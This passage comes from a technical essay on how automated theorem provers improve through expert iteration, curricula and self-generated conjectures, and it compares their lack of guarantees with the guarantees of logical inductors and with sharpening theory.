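| HyperTree Proof Search, after and before online training (Lample and colleagues) | Unseen Metamath theorems | 9.8 (8 searches) | 11.2 (32 searches) |
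| Lean-STaR, after and before expert iteration (Lin, Sun and colleagues) | miniF2F | 2.0 (32) | 0.8 (64) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after and before reinforcement learning (Lin and colleagues) | miniF2F | 1.8 (32) | 2.7 (25,600) |
| Goedel-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which wrote its first proofs (Lin and colleagues) | miniF2F | 7.6 (32) | 6.2 (25,600) |
| Modified GRPO, after and before (He and colleagues) | Lean Workbook, held out | 6.0 (32) | 5.7 (128) |
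| Modified GRPO, after and before (He and colleagues) | miniF2F | 1.7 (32) | 1.4 (128) |

The lead shrinks in four of the six rows, but none of the curves cross. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with GRPO from the same supervised model that He and colleagues used. The GRPO-trained model was still ahead after 25,600 attempts, so GRPO doesn't always produce a crossing. The amount and variety of training data may matter, although a lead of 2.7 points is only about seven problems.

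Goedel-Prover's 57.6% with 32 attempts also beats the 54.9% that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 reached with 3,200. Since its predecessor scored lower even with a hundred times as many attempts, Goedel-Prover did not just learn to produce the same proofs more reliably. It may still have relied on abilities already in its base model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, for which Lin and colleagues give no comparable curve of score against attempts. Further training with reinforcement learning and DPO raised Goedel-Prover's score with 32 attempts above 60%, but additional attempts then helped less, which fits the pattern Yue and colleagues described.

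The last two rows of the table show one training run's results on two tests. The modified GRPO raised the model's score by about 6 points on 200 theorems from Lean Workbook, the source of its training theorems, but by less than 2 points on miniF2F. He et al. kept those 200 theorems out of their own training, but the model may have seen some of them before, because DeepSeek had already used Lean Workbook to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5.

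More attempts do not always solve more problems. *Compile to Compress* reports that a Kimina prover with 8 billion parameters solved 10 PutnamBench problems with 64 attempts at each, and still 10 with 256. If training then enabled such a model to solve an eleventh problem in a few attempts, it would make little practical difference whether the proof's probability before training was one in a billion or zero.

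### From easy problems to hard ones

Benchmarks mix many kinds of problems, so they can't measure how far a learned pattern extends. Experiments on a single kind of problem with adjustable difficulty test something closer to the indexed families that logical inductors learn.

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained models on short problems, had them answer slightly longer ones, and trained them on their own answers. After many rounds, models that had started with 10-digit addition could add 100-digit numbers, and their progress showed no clear sign of levelling off. Models improved similarly on tasks such as copying text and solving mazes.

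A program could easily have checked the sums, but the method does not rely on one. For some tasks, the researchers used two filters instead. A length filter discards answers that are much shorter than others to problems of the same size, since models often drop digits. A majority vote keeps an answer if several separately trained models agree on it. If three models each make mistakes in 10% of cases, independently of one another, at least two of them are wrong in 2.8% of cases. But if they all make the same carrying error, the wrong sum passes the vote and joins the training data. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter how many models make the same mistake.

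The addition model is closer to a logical inductor than a prover is in one respect, because it states the answer to a long sum without proving it, much as an inductor sets a price before a proof arrives. However, the deductive process eventually settles the inductor's bets, whereas nothing outside the addition model confirms its answers beyond 10 digits. The model also moves to longer sums gradually, training on each new length before it tries the next, so its success at 100 digits does not mean that it had learned the general rule when it could add only 10-digit numbers.

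In the Equations environment of Lample and colleagues, a prover moves from easy theorems to harder ones, and every proof is checked exactly. The model first learned from randomly generated theorems, which it could soon prove every time. It then practised on 160 textbook-style identities, such as a formula for sin(4x), without seeing any proofs of them. By the end of training it had proved 91.3% of them, including one with a proof of 117 steps. A model that did not learn from its searches never passed 36% with a similar number of attempts. Learning from earlier successes therefore let the model prove harder identities than resampling alone did. But the prover practised on all 160 identities, so the experiment does not show how well it would do on new ones.

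An exact check doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to solve harder problems, either. He et al. built a toy problem in which a small network sees ten numbers and chooses one of 128 actions. Each action has a hidden score that depends on the numbers, and the network earns a reward if the score passes a threshold. They trained the network using GRPO with a low threshold and tested it with higher ones, which fewer actions can pass. Its results improved at the training threshold. At the higher thresholds, its success rate over 32 attempts fell as training went on, and at the highest it dropped almost to the level of chance. The network had concentrated on actions that passed the low threshold and had stopped trying the rarer ones needed to pass the higher thresholds. When the researchers gave larger rewards for rare successes, results at the higher thresholds improved instead.

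## How much of the improvement comes from the choice of problems?

An enumerator lists theorems in a fixed order, so it does not need a curriculum, which is a set of statements to attempt and the order to attempt them in. A prover in expert iteration learns nothing from statements it never solves and almost nothing from statements it always solves, so its progress depends on getting statements it solves only some of the time.

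How much a prover can gain from a statement in one round of training depends on how often it already solves that statement. If it succeeds in one attempt out of eight, training on the accepted proofs can at best make every attempt succeed. Each of those proofs then becomes eight times as likely, which is three doublings. For a solve rate p, the room for improvement is log₂(1/p) doublings. The hardest statements have the most room, but the prover can use it only after finding a proof, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^16 with 16 attempts. Multiplying this probability by log₂(1/p) gives a rough measure of the possible gain from a statement in one round.

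| Solve rate | Chance of a proof in 16 attempts | Room for improvement (doublings) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 13.3 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 15% | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 81% | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | over 99.99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The product peaks at a solve rate of about 10%. The measure leaves out how training on one proof helps the prover solve other statements, which is the reason for having a curriculum. A prover that solves a hard statement once per million attempts would need 62,500 rounds, on average, to find its first proof. If it first trained on five groups of easier statements, and each group raised its solve rate on the hard statement tenfold, the rate would reach 10% and a single round would probably be enough.

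### Synthetic inequalities

Polu and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 with a program that generates inequalities of adjustable difficulty. The program combines positive variables and a few whole numbers into larger expressions, using operations such as multiplication, square roots and logarithms, and keeps track of their signs. The first difficulty setting, N_S, is the number of these combining steps. The program then inserts the expressions into well-known inequalities, such as Cauchy–Schwarz or the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The second setting, N_D, is the depth, or the number of further steps composed with the result. For example, the program can form A + C ≤ B + D from A ≤ B and C ≤ D. A third of the time it transforms the existing inequality, for instance by squaring both sides.

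With both settings at zero, one of the generated statements is that for positive a and b,

67^0.8 · a^0.1 · b^0.1 ≤ 0.8 · 67 + 0.1a + 0.1b.

This uses the inequality between means once. An example at depth 4 fills several lines and combines Cauchy's, Young's and Bernoulli's inequalities. Every statement is true by construction, so the collection has none of the false entries that autoformalization produces.

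Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities without proofs, 100 for each combination of N_S from 0 to 7 and N_D from 0 to 6. To get the model started, they supplied proofs of another 100 easy inequalities, all of depth 1. In each round, the prover searched once for a proof of every inequality and every training theorem from mathlib, then trained on the proofs it had found. A second run made the same searches in each round but never retrained the model.

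Depth was the main source of difficulty. The run with retraining proved six of the 800 statements at depth 6, while the run without retraining proved none of them. Nobody had given the model a proof of a generated inequality deeper than 1, so it probably reached depth 6 by learning from its own proofs at the depths in between.

Six out of 800 is less than 1%, and a longer search without retraining might have found some of those proofs too. The comparison also tests retraining more directly than it tests the curriculum. The solve-rate calculation suggests that the easier statements were necessary, but running the same loop on depth-6 statements alone would have tested this.

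Retraining also takes computing time that a prover could use to search. Polu and colleagues accounted for this in an experiment that used only mathlib, with a fixed set of about 25,000 training theorems. They fitted a curve to the results of search without retraining. They then shifted the curve to estimate how that method would do on held-out theorems if it also had the time that expert iteration uses for training theorems and retraining. Expert iteration still improved faster. Over eight rounds, its success rate with one attempt at each held-out theorem rose from 56.3% to 62.6%.

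The prover improved in this experiment without any new problems. It already had human proofs of all the training theorems, but it found other proofs. The average length of its proofs fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0, and the number of training theorems it could prove rose from 17,390 to 19,476.

### Adding competition problems

Because miniF2F consists of exercises and mathlib contains few, Polu and colleagues translated 327 problems into Lean by hand, 302 of them from two textbooks for school competitions. They added these problems and the synthetic inequalities to the mathlib theorems and ran the loop again, with eight attempts at each competition problem per round.

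| Model | Validation, 1 attempt | Validation, 64 attempts | Test, 1 attempt | Test, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model with a critic | 28.5% | 41.2% | 25.9% | 33.6% |
| After expert iteration on mathlib | 31.3% | 44.1% | 27.2% | 35.2% |
| After expert iteration on all three sources | 33.6% | 47.3% | 29.6% | 36.6% |

The scores are for the two halves of miniF2F, neither of which was in the training set. Depending on the column, the extra statements account for 45 to 65% of the total gain. These shares are based on small numbers, such as a gain of 2.4 points, or about six problems, on the test half with one attempt. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the competition problems from that of the inequalities.

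The full run made about 33,000 searches per round, compared with 25,000 for mathlib alone. To control for this, Polu and colleagues also ran the mathlib loop with two searches per theorem, and credit the gain to the new statements. But on held-out mathlib theorems, the model trained on all three sources scored 61.7% with one attempt, slightly below the 62.6% of the model trained on mathlib alone.

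By the end, the prover had solved 100 of the 327 problems. Polu and colleagues suspected that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. Writing more by hand would have been slow, and they suggested using machine translation to produce them in larger numbers.

### Larger collections

A few months later, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tried this in Isabelle, a proof system comparable to Lean. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, they used Codex, OpenAI's language model for code, to translate 3,908 school competition problems. Isabelle accepted the syntax of 3,363 of the translations, but when the researchers checked 150 of Codex's translations by hand, only 38 were perfect.

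The problems were still useful for training. An existing prover, Thor, proved 782 of the translated statements in the first round and 1,011 in the second. Its score on the test half of miniF2F rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after one round of training and to 35.2% after two. Thor probably trained on some proofs of mistranslated problems. A mistranslation is harmless when the result is still a reasonable problem of similar difficulty, since the prover can learn a method from it.

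Lin and colleagues had a far larger collection for Goedel-Prover, with 1.64 million autoformalized statements in addition to those from Lean Workbook. They trained provers on subsets of different sizes and found that the average score on three test sets rose consistently with subset size. The finished Goedel-Prover wrote the proofs for all the subsets, so the experiment shows only that more proved statements make better training data. A small collection could do more harm in the full loop, because the prover would also have fewer easy statements to help it learn to prove the hard ones.

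They also tested variety, using the two translation models with different styles.

| Source of training statements | miniF2F | ProofNet | Held-out Numina problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| First translation model | 56.5% | 13.8% | 59.6% |
| Second translation model | 56.2% | 15.2% | 60.0% |
| Both | 57.6% | 15.2% | 61.2% |

Compared with the better single style, using both styles added about one point on two of the test sets and nothing on ProofNet. Part of this small gain could come from the mixed set being larger, unless the researchers trimmed it to the size of the others.

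The kind of mathematics made a clearer difference. Across training rounds and settings, Goedel-Prover's scores on ProofNet tended to fall when its scores on the other test sets rose. Lin and colleagues attribute this to ProofNet and mathlib being mostly about manipulating mathematical concepts, while the other sets contain more olympiad-style problems. Training on more competition problems therefore improves a prover mainly at competition problems.

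AlphaProof, which was trained on roughly 80 million statements, is a much stronger prover than Goedel-Prover. But the two systems also differ in search and training method, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the extra statements contributed.

### When the supply of problems is fixed

*Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) identified this difficulty before *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* did. It considers a contest in which two versions of a prover compete to prove more statements from a fixed list. Suppose the list consists of 100 theorems from an Isabelle archive and Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem about writing even numbers as sums of two primes. Once a version can prove all 100 theorems, the contest no longer shows which small changes to it are improvements, because none of them is enough to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

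Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, measured a similar stall in practice. They trained a prover on an Isabelle translation of Lean Workbook until it had solved 11.4% of the statements, then had it attempt the remaining 79,000. Of 2.5 million attempted proofs, 131 were correct. The prover had already solved about 10,000 statements, so another round of expert iteration would have added little more than 1% to its store of proofs. Retraining on so few new proofs had almost no effect.

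A prover can keep improving even when its supply of problems is fixed. In the mathlib experiment by Polu and colleagues, the success rate on held-out theorems kept rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. At that rate, going from four rounds to eight gains about as much as going from one to two. Mathlib's theorems are all true and range widely in difficulty, so the prover could keep finding statements slightly harder than the ones it had already solved.

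Many of Lean Workbook's statements, by contrast, have no proof. Dong and Ma examined 20 that their prover had not solved in Lean and found that 13 were unprovable, some because the original problem left out an assumption. From this sample they estimate that the highest possible score on the collection is between 38.7% and 68.5%. A prover that has solved 28.5% of the statements may therefore have solved between about 42% and 74% of the provable ones. When a prover's progress stalls on such a collection, part of the reason is that it is running out of provable statements.

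Adding statements restarts progress, at least for a while, as it did for Goedel-Prover. Lin and colleagues also tried splitting up hard problems. OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote a proof, a program reduced it to an outline, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 tried to fill the gaps. This solved 76 of the 244 problems in miniF2F's validation half, but only one of them was not among the 158 that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 could solve without an outline.

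### Provers that make their own problems

A prover could avoid running out of problems by inventing them. Poesia and colleagues built a system that does this, called Minimo, in 2024. It starts with random weights and only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or group theory. The same model proposes conjectures and guides the search for their proofs. It aims for conjectures that are hard but provable, so they have to become harder as the prover improves.

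Minimo works in a simplified formal language with a finite choice of steps, and its training lasted five rounds. Dong and Ma took the idea to Lean and Isabelle, with a model that had already trained on human mathematics. Their system, STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), uses one language model both to write conjectures and to prove them. A round works as follows:

1. The model reads a statement it has proved, the proof, and a lemma used in the proof. It writes a new conjecture related to them.
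2. It makes 32 attempts to prove each conjecture and each unsolved statement in the existing collection. The conjectures get no more than half of the attempts.
3. Lean or Isabelle checks the proofs. Correct proofs train the prover if it solved the statement in fewer than half of its attempts.
4. A conjecture becomes an example for the conjecturer if between one and eight of the 32 attempts succeeded and a successful proof used the lemma.

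The range in step 4 corresponds to solve rates of about 3 to 25%, which includes the best rates from the calculation at the start of this section. A model can make a statement hard to prove just by making it complicated, so Dong and Ma discard the 20% of the remaining conjectures whose proofs are shortest relative to the length of the statement. They also give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unsolved statements in the collection, to stop the model from concentrating on a single topic.

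One of the statements in the collection is that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. The model used it to produce the conjecture that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. The new statement is harder, but expanding the power and using x ≥ 0 proves both. Another conjecture is that the remainder is at most 1 when xⁿ − 1 is divided by x − 1. This is true but an odd thing to prove, since the remainder is always 0.

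In the Isabelle experiment, the prover solved at least 47% of the generated conjectures but almost none of the unsolved statements. Dong and Ma also took two checkpoints from the training run and continued from each with ordinary expert iteration. Both times, expert iteration solved fewer new statements than STP did with the same number of attempts. Since both methods started from the same model, this is their best evidence that the conjectures caused the improvement.

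The main Lean run lasted 48 rounds and produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. It solved 28.5% of Lean Workbook, about twice the previous best of 13.2%, which came from a different prover. Training also improved results on problems outside the training set. A shorter run that practised only on Lean Workbook and its own conjectures raised the model's score on miniF2F's test half, with 128 attempts, from 50.4% to 57.2%. When Dong and Ma retrained the final model with and without the proofs of conjectures, including them added 2 to 3 points on miniF2F and ProofNet. So most of the gain on new problems did not depend on training the final model on those proofs, although the conjectures had helped it solve more of Lean Workbook during the run.

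Goedel-Prover made similar progress on Lean Workbook without inventing any problems. It solved 29,700 of 140,000 statements, while STP solved roughly 25,000 of the 89,000 that remained after deduplication. On PutnamBench, STP solved eight problems with 3,200 attempts at each, while Goedel-Prover had solved seven with 512. Inventing problems and translating more of them both seem to have met the need for statements of suitable difficulty.

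Dong and Ma want an algorithm that can improve indefinitely without new data. STP still uses the existing collection, since its conjectures start from statements there and the weighting keeps them close to the unsolved ones. Its results show that invented problems can postpone a stall for about 50 rounds, but not how far the method would get with the same collection if it ran for much longer.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, give conditions under which such a system would keep proving more theorems. They treat all theorems as points in a graph and connect two if every prover of a given type has nearly the same solve rate on both. The conjecturer moves at random from theorems in the current training set to their neighbours, and the prover trains on the resulting theorems. If the graph is well enough connected and the prover generalises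 reliably within each training set, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

"Well enough connected" means that for every finite set of theorems, at least some fixed share of its connections lead out of the set. In a tree where every point has three neighbours, a connected set of n points has n + 2 connections leading out, so the set can grow by a constant factor each round. A chain, where each theorem connects only to the one before and the one after, fails the condition. A stretch of 1,000 theorems in the middle has only two connections leading out, the same as a stretch of ten. A family such as sums of n-digit numbers could form such a chain if nothing else connected to it, and the prover would then advance by at most a constant amount per round.

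The number of theorems can grow exponentially without covering much mathematics. Chen and Li point out that the new theorems could all be increasingly complicated arithmetic problems, and that Minimo's conjectures became longer and more complicated rather than deeper. They propose measuring diversity by counting every theorem within a few steps of one the prover can already prove. If two provers can each prove six theorems, but one prover's theorems come from a single cluster and the other's from two, the second has more new theorems within reach. Their improved conjecturer looks for neighbouring theorems that increase this count. How well it works in Lean depends on whether real theorems form a graph like the one Chen and Li assume.

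Invented theorems can also help prove later ones. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a loop in which the model's input for a new conjecture includes theorems proved earlier. The model can imitate their proofs or cite the theorems as lemmas. It gets up to 16 tries and receives Lean's error messages after each failure.

### AlphaProof's training on a single problem

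AlphaProof's test-time training is an extreme case of choosing problems. When a problem is too hard for its ordinary search, the system generates a very large number of variants, including simpler and more general ones, and trains on them until it proves the original or runs out of time. By the solve-rate calculation, the original problem contributes almost nothing to training while its solve rate is close to zero, but some of the variants are easy enough to solve, and learning to prove them may raise the solve rate on the original.

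At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after days of computation. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, two were in algebra and one was in number theory. AlphaProof did not solve either of the combinatorics problems.

On one reading, this is narrow adaptation, because the system spends days adjusting its network to one small region of mathematics. A student who practised thousands of versions of an exam question would not get credit for a broad understanding of the subject. The training also may not help with the next problem. If the network has to repeat the process for every hard problem, it has not learned the general patterns those problems share.

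AlphaProof can also be read as having a general skill that it applies to one problem at a time. Mathematicians often approach a hard problem through special cases and related questions, and they too may learn things that are useful only for that problem. The procedure is the same for algebra and number theory, and it can begin only if the network can already prove some of the variants, which requires broad ability from the main training. The network also had to generalise from the variants to a problem it had never proved, although the system is designed to keep the variants close to that problem.

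The Olympiad result fits both readings, and three solved problems are too few to decide between them. An experimenter could save the network after it trains on variants of one problem, then test it on three groups of new problems: close variants of that problem, other problems in the same field, and problems in other fields. The control would be a copy of the original network given the same computing time for search alone. Gains on the close variants alone would support the first reading. If the adapted network also did better on other problems in the same field, it would have learned something more general from its training than how to solve one problem.

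## Could expert iteration have a guarantee like the logical inductor's?

Experiments show how a prover performs only on the problems tested. A logical inductor, by contrast, is proven to assign probabilities that approach 1 in a timely manner to the theorems in any efficiently computable sequence, however long their proofs are. No comparable theorem is known for expert iteration, and the inductor's construction shows what is missing.

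### Where the inductor's guarantee comes from

The proof works because the 2016 algorithm includes every efficient trader from some day on and sets prices at which all the traders together can gain almost nothing.

To include every efficient trader, Garrabrant and colleagues list all pairs of a computer program and a polynomial time limit. The kth pair defines trader k, which enters the market on day k. Each day from then on, the algorithm runs the kth program for as many steps as its limit allows that day. If the program outputs a valid trading strategy, trader k follows it that day, and otherwise trader k does nothing. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to determine in advance whether a program trades well or even finishes.

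Suitable prices exist because each trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. Suppose the traders' combined order for a sentence is 10 × (0.6 − p) shares at price p, so they buy below 60 cents and sell above. At 60 cents they trade nothing, so they can't profit. If they want to buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price at one dollar, the most a share can pay, so they still can't profit. With many sentences, each order may depend on all the prices, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that prices leaving no profit still exist. The algorithm finds a close approximation to them by trying one list of fractions after another.

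The combined trader's gains of at most 2^−n dollars on day n add up to no more than one dollar over all time. A copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^−(k+b) in the combination, and all the other copies together can lose at most two dollars. It follows that this copy can never gain more than

3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

Therefore, no efficient trader can make unlimited gains. The same formula shows why we can infer so little from the guarantee about any particular day. Suppose trader 10 has a budget of one dollar and makes 10 cents each time the market underprices a theorem in some pattern. It could do this 61,440 times before reaching the limit. For trader 100, the number is about 8 × 10^31. The market may correct its prices much sooner, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

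These numbers are so large because the list of traders is infinite and later traders have tiny weights. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their method also works with a smaller class of traders, though the resulting market loses some of its properties. If someone chose 1,000 traders in advance and gave them equal weights and budgets of one dollar, the same reasoning would limit each trader's gains to less than $2,000. That guarantee would be much stronger, but it would cover only those 1,000 traders.

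### What gradient training lacks

Gradient training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its average error on a set of examples. The argument that nothing in this process is known to do the work of the inductor's market runs as follows:

1. The inductor's guarantee covers a pattern because some trader bets on that pattern.
2. A network of fixed size can represent only finitely many patterns, and training may fail to find some of those.
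3. The inductor's prices leave no trader a lasting profit. Training settles where no small change in the weights reduces the average error, which is a weaker condition.
4. The deductive process eventually settles the bets on every theorem, while a policy trains only on the proofs in its store.
5. The inductor's proof therefore does not carry over to a prover, and no known property of gradient training fills the gaps.

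The conclusion concerns proofs of guarantees and doesn't establish what provers can do. A learner might have a guarantee for reasons unrelated to traders. The limit on network size is also less severe because researchers can use larger networks in later rounds, and a model that reasons at length can carry out procedures too long for a single pass through its network.

The more serious difference is between a market that traders can't profit from and a network that small changes can't improve. Learning some patterns may reduce the error only after thousands of weights have changed together. Training can then stop before the network learns the pattern. In the market, a trader that already follows the pattern starts making money as soon as the first bets settle.

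The best reply is that a large network may represent a vast number of patterns at once, and that training weakens those that fail. When a pattern predicts the wrong proof step, the error rises and the next update reduces the pattern's influence, much as a losing trader runs out of money. One can also treat each possible direction of change in the weights as a trader, which profits if a small move in that direction would reduce the error. When training settles, none of these traders profits. The market is large, since a model with 7 billion weights has 7 billion independent directions.

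Garrabrant and colleagues suggested an experiment along these lines in 2016. They proposed choosing a limited area of reasoning and a collection of very fast traders, then using gradient descent to find approximately stable prices. They wrote that whether the result would learn to respect logical patterns remained to be tested. They had some reason for optimism. Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis, cannot be computed, but practical methods that combine many predictors in a similar way often work well.

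This makes it plausible that a network could learn some patterns ahead of proof, but doesn't guarantee it. Nobody can list the patterns that a large network represents or say which ones a guarantee would cover. A pattern may also lose its influence before the evidence for it arrives. The inductor avoids this by giving every trader copies with larger and larger budgets, so if early losses bankrupt one copy, others remain in the market. Representing more patterns also doesn't supply missing evidence, since training the policy on proofs doesn't penalize a wrong belief about a statement that the prover never proves.

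### Theorems that no search can reach

Some theorems are easy to write down but have proofs too long for any search to find. To construct a family of them, let f(n) be a tower of n twos, where each value is 2 raised to the power of the one before.

| n | f(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits |

Let S(n) be the statement "this statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic of f(n) or fewer characters". Kurt Gödel showed how to write self-referring statements like this in the language of arithmetic. The sequence of these statements is efficiently computable because S(n) can describe the tower without writing out its value.

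Assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If S(n) had a proof of at most f(n) characters, Peano arithmetic could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that S(n) is false. That would make it inconsistent, so S(n) has no proof that short. S(n) is the statement that no such proof exists, so it is true. It also has a longer proof, which rules out every string of up to f(n) characters, one by one, as a proof of S(n). Each S(n) is therefore a theorem whose shortest proof has more than f(n) characters.

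The first three are easy, because any proof of S(n) contains S(n) itself, which is already longer than 16 characters. From S(5) on, no physical computer could write out a proof, so a prover that works in Peano arithmetic will never have an accepted proof of S(5) to train on, whatever its budget. The negation of S(5) is false and has no proof either, so an accurate critic gives both a value of zero, as with the 18-digit divisions that GPT-f cannot prove. To be right about S(5) in time, the prover would need a separate belief, such as a stated probability.

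A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic must eventually hold such beliefs, pricing S(n) near 1 by day n once n is large enough. In the proof, a trader buys underpriced theorems but never holds more than one unsettled share in total. In the standard deductive process, a proof arrives on the day that matches its length. If the trader spends its whole allowance on S(5), it must wait more than 2^65,536 days to bet again. Other traders might correct the prices sooner by using logical connections to other statements, but the theory puts no bound on when. For this family, the inductor has a guarantee that the policy cannot have, but the guarantee is useless in practice.

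Adding an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent makes it possible to formalise the argument above and prove every S(n) at manageable length. Lean's rules are already strong enough to prove that consistency, so a Lean prover could in principle do the same. But applying the construction to Lean's own rules yields a new family of statements that no Lean prover can prove at manageable length.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result about more natural statements. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, an inductor becomes nearly certain by day n that its theory has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. They acknowledge that this is unimpressive on its own, since a program that trusts every theory until someone finds a contradiction would do the same. So they also prove that an inductor learns to distrust inconsistent theories, provided an efficient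 method can list them, even if the shortest proofs of contradiction are very long. The inconsistent theories serve the same purpose as the false sums in the proposed test of timely learning.

### What theory exists for self-training

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, prove a guarantee for a single round of self-training. They propose that a model can improve by training on its own answers, without new information, because it can recognise good answers more easily than it can produce them. Training then makes it more likely to produce the answers it rates highly, a process they call sharpening.

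In their main theorems, the model's rating of an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole text. The most probable text can be hard to find. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, it picks one of ten equally likely endings, and after B it always writes the same ending. A program that picks the most likely word at each step starts with A and ends up with an answer that has a probability of 6%, while the answer that starts with B has a probability of 40%.

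One of the algorithms that Huang and colleagues analyse samples N answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest rating and fine-tunes the model on it. With a proof checker's verdict in place of the rating, this is a round of expert iteration. The number of samples it needs depends on the coverage coefficient,

C = E[1 / π(y*(x) | x)].

Here x is a prompt, π is the starting model, y*(x) is the set of answers with the highest probability under π, and E is the average over the distribution of prompts. The coverage assumption is that C is not too large, which means the starting model already produces the best answers fairly often.

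With coverage, and a model class Π that can represent the result of choosing the best of N answers, the algorithm succeeds with high probability. For all but a share ε of prompts, the trained model gives the best answers a total probability of at least 1 − δ. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples is proportional to

C · log|Π| / (δ · ε²).

Halving ε therefore requires about four times as many samples.

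Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers from the starting model and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to C, again apart from logarithmic factors. Without coverage, C can be as large as the number of possible answers, which grows exponentially with their length. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement, but it needs another assumption, roughly that what the model learns from some answers carries over to others.

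Their experiments provide some support for the idea of sharpening. On six tasks with seven models, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat picking the most likely word at each step. But the choice still depended on the model's own probabilities, and the answer with the highest probability can be wrong.

For a prover, the natural counterpart of y*(x) is the set of accepted proofs of a statement x. The probability in the formula becomes the solve rate p, and C becomes the average of 1/p. Huang and colleagues do not prove their theorem for this case, but a short calculation gives part of it. The chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which is at most 1/(e·p·N), where e is about 2.718. The expected share of statements still unproved after N attempts each is therefore at most C/(e·N).

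Suppose a prover solves half its statements in 50% of attempts and the other half in 0.1%. Then C is the average of 2 and 1,000, or 501, and nearly all of it comes from the harder half. After 1,000 attempts at each statement, the formula's upper limit on the share still unproved is 18.4%, and the true share is also about 18.4%. After 10,000 attempts, the limit is 1.8%. If the harder half had a solve rate of zero, C would be infinite and the formula would give no useful limit. A single unreachable statement such as S(5) would also make C infinite, even if the prover could easily prove everything else.

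Even with good coverage, this kind of guarantee is narrower than the inductor's. It covers new statements from the same source as the training statements, and ensures only that the trained model will reliably give answers the starting model could already give with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues interpret reinforcement learning on informal problems in a similar way. The inductor's guarantee covers later members of a sequence, even when they are much harder than the earlier ones. The sharpening theorem, for example, would guarantee nothing about 36-digit sums for a prover trained on sums of up to 18 digits.

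The theorem also covers only one round. In repeated rounds, each trained model could become the next starting model and might have better coverage of harder statements. Chen and Li's conditions for exponential growth apply to this repeated process, but they assume that the prover generalises reliably from each training set, which is the main thing a guarantee would have to establish.

### What the inductor's guarantee costs

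The 2016 algorithm has no useful running time. It sets each day's prices by testing one list of fractions after another against the possible truth assignments for the sentences the traders want to trade. A set of 100 independent sentences has about 10^30 assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the running time isn't well defined until someone fixes the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) observes that the theory offers no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks. The theory also sets no upper limits on what a reasoner with bounded resources can achieve.

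A faster algorithm would not remove the other delay, the number of days an inductor needs to become confident, which no program can calculate if the theory can represent all computable functions. To prove this result, Proposition 5.5.1 of the 2016 paper, suppose there were such a program f. Given a theorem φ and a margin ε, it would return a day after which the price of φ always stays above 1 − ε. One could then find out whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel:

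1. Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer yes.
2. Look for whole numbers b and n such that n is greater than f(φ, 1/b) but the price of φ on day n is 1 − 1/b or less. If such a pair turns up, answer no.

If φ is a theorem, the first search finds a proof, and the second never succeeds, because success would mean that f was wrong. If φ is not a theorem, the first search finds nothing, but the price settles below 1, so for a large enough b it stays at or below 1 − 1/b from some day on, and the second search succeeds. The procedure therefore always gives the right answer. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of such a theory, so f cannot exist.

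The proof needs computable probabilities that approach 1 for every theorem and settle below 1 for every other sentence, but it uses little else about the market. If a prover's stated probabilities had these properties over an infinite run, no program could calculate their delays either. So no improvement to expert iteration could provide both the inductor's full guarantee and a way to calculate the delays. That could be possible for a guarantee covering a narrower class of sentences, such as those about sums of whole numbers.

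A logical inductor also doesn't select which claims to work on. One of the standards that Garrabrant and colleagues collect for reasoning about logic, Desideratum 15, is that a reasoner should be able to concentrate on the claims that matter for a decision and use its computing time efficiently. Their algorithm doesn't meet this standard, so someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture has no obvious way to direct it towards that question and has to wait while it assigns probabilities to everything else.

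The purpose of a prover's search is to choose what to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine combining a prover with a logical inductor, an idea they call purely speculative. A program with limited resources could try to prove Goldbach's conjecture and use a partly trained inductor to estimate which other facts are likely to be related.

### Levin's universal search

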